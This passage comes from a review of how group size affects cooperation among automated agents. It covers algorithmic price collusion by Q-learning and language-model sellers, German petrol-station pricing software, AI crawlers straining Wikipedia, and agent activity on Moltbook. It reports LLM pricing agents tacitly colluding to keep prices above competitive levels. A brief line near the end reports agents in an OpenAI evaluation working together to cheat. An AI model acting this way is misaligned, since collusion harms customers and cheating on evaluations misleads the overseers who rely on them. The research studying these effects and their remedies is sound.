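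Customers benefited less from the extra sellers than these percentages suggest. If all sellers charge the same price, the profits in the table correspond to a price of about 1.77 with two sellers and 1.63 with four. But the competitive price falls too, so customers still pay 22% more than the competitive price with four sellers, compared with 20% more with two.

Researchers now dispute whether punishment keeps these prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same two-seller market and then stopped them from learning. Prices were high, and forcing one seller to cut its price again led to a price war, but so did forcing it to raise its price. A seller could have earned 17.5% more on average by responding optimally to its partner, but the programs had never found this response.

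Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired programs that had trained separately, and the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80%. The decline that Calvano and colleagues found with more sellers may therefore be due more to the difficulty of getting several programs to settle into a shared pattern than to a weaker threat of retaliation.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can raise prices much faster than Q-learning programs. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers from two to five. All the sellers ran on the same version of DeepSeek-R1 and were told to value future profits. The researchers ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

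Keppo and colleagues compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The fourth column below instead uses the competitive price for each number of sellers, assuming that the added sellers were identical to the first two.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Above the competitive price for that number | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 195 |
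| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | not within 1,000 |

The price for five sellers is the lowest that any of them charged in the final round, so the average was probably higher. Customers paid the most with three sellers and the least with five. But relative to what competition would have produced, four sellers cooperated about as successfully as two, and five still kept prices up. Three sellers reached the monopoly price for a market of their size, 2.00, which may have been easier to agree on because it is a round number.

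The choice of model can matter more than the number of sellers. Lee ran each market 20 times, always with four sellers. Sellers running on Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the possible gain in profit, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT-5-nano captured none, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. This range is much wider than the difference Calvano and colleagues found between two sellers and four.

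When Lee mixed the models, Gemini tended to set the high price, while Claude and DeepSeek free-rode by pricing slightly below it and earned more. Unequal size can have a similar effect. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five sellers running on GPT-4 chose how much to produce. The four largest, which together held 95% of the market, limited output to keep the price up. The smallest produced more than it would have under competition and sold it at the high price. Olson expected the same "exploitation" of large members by small ones.

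Evidence is mixed on whether prices are higher when agents can see their rivals' prices. Keppo and colleagues found that prices in a two-seller market were 22% above the competitive level when both sellers could see each other's past prices, and 7% above it when one could not. But *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that prices approached the competitive level in some set-ups where agents could see rivals' prices and received a summary of past ones. The way agents receive information may matter more than what they can see.

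A new seller that enters unpredictably can also bring down high prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three remedies on sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt only partly reduced prices, expected damages for overcharging brought them close to the competitive level, and a seller that entered at random pushed them below it. Random entry adds both a competitor and uncertainty, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of having more sellers. Warnings may work better on other models. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, an instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5-mini's prices down almost to cost.

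The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a simulation in which profits fell quickly as the number of firms rose but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten firms.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, changed. Stations do not disclose which software they use, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks, according to a summary with the same title by Clark and Ershov (2023). About 20% of stations met this criterion.

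Stations that buy software may differ in other ways from those that do not. To reduce this problem, the study used estimates based on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, since a brand's head office can encourage adoption for reasons unrelated to conditions at one station. The researchers estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

The increase occurred only where stations had local competitors. This helps rule out explanations such as better demand prediction, which should also have helped stations with no rival nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. Where all had adopted it, stations became more likely to match a price cut immediately but no more likely to follow an increase. A seller that expects a quick response has less to gain from undercutting.

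The timing also fits gradual learning. In a 2020 draft of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software.

These results concern how many competitors use software more than how many competitors there are. The detailed comparison does not go beyond three stations, so it does not show whether the effect would shrink with ten. The researchers also could not see whether neighbouring stations used the same program. If they did, a single supplier might have been coordinating their prices, and a three-station market would have had fewer than three independent decision-makers.

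### Crawlers on a public website

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies their contents, often to train AI models. A site's server capacity is a common-pool resource. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from Wikipedia and its sister sites had risen by 50% since January 2024, and that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the sites, attributed the rise to AI crawlers.

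Crawlers can use a disproportionate amount of capacity for the number of requests they make. According to slides by Wikimedia, 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic comes from bots. People tend to read popular pages, which the sites store in caches close to readers after recent requests. Crawlers also request rarely read pages, and these requests are more likely to reach the main data centres.

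Wikimedia can absorb huge surges of readers, but a small library or archive may have a single server. Suppose that server can produce 50 rarely viewed pages a second. Ten crawlers that each request four of these pages a second would leave some capacity for readers, but fifteen would overload the server.

A slow site does little harm to a crawler operator that has already copied its pages, but readers and volunteer editors need the site every day. Crawlers can also be hard to identify, because each crawler reports its own name with each request and that name may be false. A site that limits one crawler may therefore see it return under another name.

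Some of this load is avoidable because, as the programmer Simon Willison points out, Wikipedia offers its contents as bulk downloads, so a company that wants all the text doesn't have to request pages one by one. Some operators may prefer to let the site bear the load, while others may not know about the downloads or may use the same crawler for every website. The traffic figures don't show whether operators are being selfish or careless.

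Wikimedia has also made paid-access agreements with companies including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These agreements resemble Ostrom's clear boundaries and make heavy users help pay for the resource's upkeep. *Mining the commons* warns that they also come close to enclosure, in which a shared resource is closed off for private gain.

None of these figures isolates the effect of group size. Traffic could have grown because there were more crawlers, because each requested more pages, or both. Without a count of independent operators, we cannot tell whether each operator showed less restraint as their number grew.

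### How many agents were on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its number of participants depends greatly on what one counts. The security company Wiz found a database that anyone could read, and its report *Hacking Moltbook* gives 1.5 million registered agents with only 17,000 people behind them, or about 88 agents per person. Moltbook's homepage, shown in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), claimed more than 2.8 million agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected posts over 40 days and found only about 120,000 accounts that had posted.

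Some of those accounts may not have been agents. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz, who wrote that the platform could not verify whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell the two apart by the timing of their posts. Agents normally check the site on a schedule, so Li treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human involvement. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

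These percentages are uncertain, because an agent that checks the site every few hours may still post irregularly if it often finds nothing to say. Li found no significant relationship between the timing of posts and either promotional language or the characteristics of the accounts' owners. After a 44-hour shutdown that required owners to reconnect their agents, accounts with irregular timing returned first, which gives the method some support.

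The accounts that did post rarely held conversations. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on the human platforms they cite. An interaction is reciprocal here if two accounts reply to each other, so this does not measure conditional cooperation. But agents that seldom meet again have little chance to reward or punish one another.

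Votes could have served as a form of monitoring, since rating a post helps others find good ones, but agents rarely voted. About 97% of comments received no upvotes, and only 1,084 of 6.7 million received a downvote. Leaked passwords and discussions of cyberattacks stayed on the site.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found a simpler explanation for this apparent second-order free-riding in a very large group. The agents regularly downloaded a checklist from the platform and followed it. They ignored general advice to upvote good posts until the platform made voting an explicit step. Limits on posting also changed their behaviour at once. The wording of one shared file may therefore have influenced the agents more than the size of the group.

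Other researchers saw more signs of a community. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and enforced their communities' norms. Both studies' findings could be true if most comments received no response but the agents that did receive one changed what they posted. Neither study compared Moltbook with a smaller version whose agents had the same instructions. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of the site, did not compare it with a similar human forum or check that every account was non-human.

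Comparing group sizes is even harder with single incidents. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation worked together to cheat, but one case cannot show whether a smaller or larger group would have been more likely to do so.

On Moltbook, a few accounts could also distort measurements of the whole population. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments in a sample of nearly 56,000 agents. After the platform intervened, their share fell to 0.5%. If sociability were measured by comment volume, it would have appeared to drop sharply, even if all the other agents had behaved as before.
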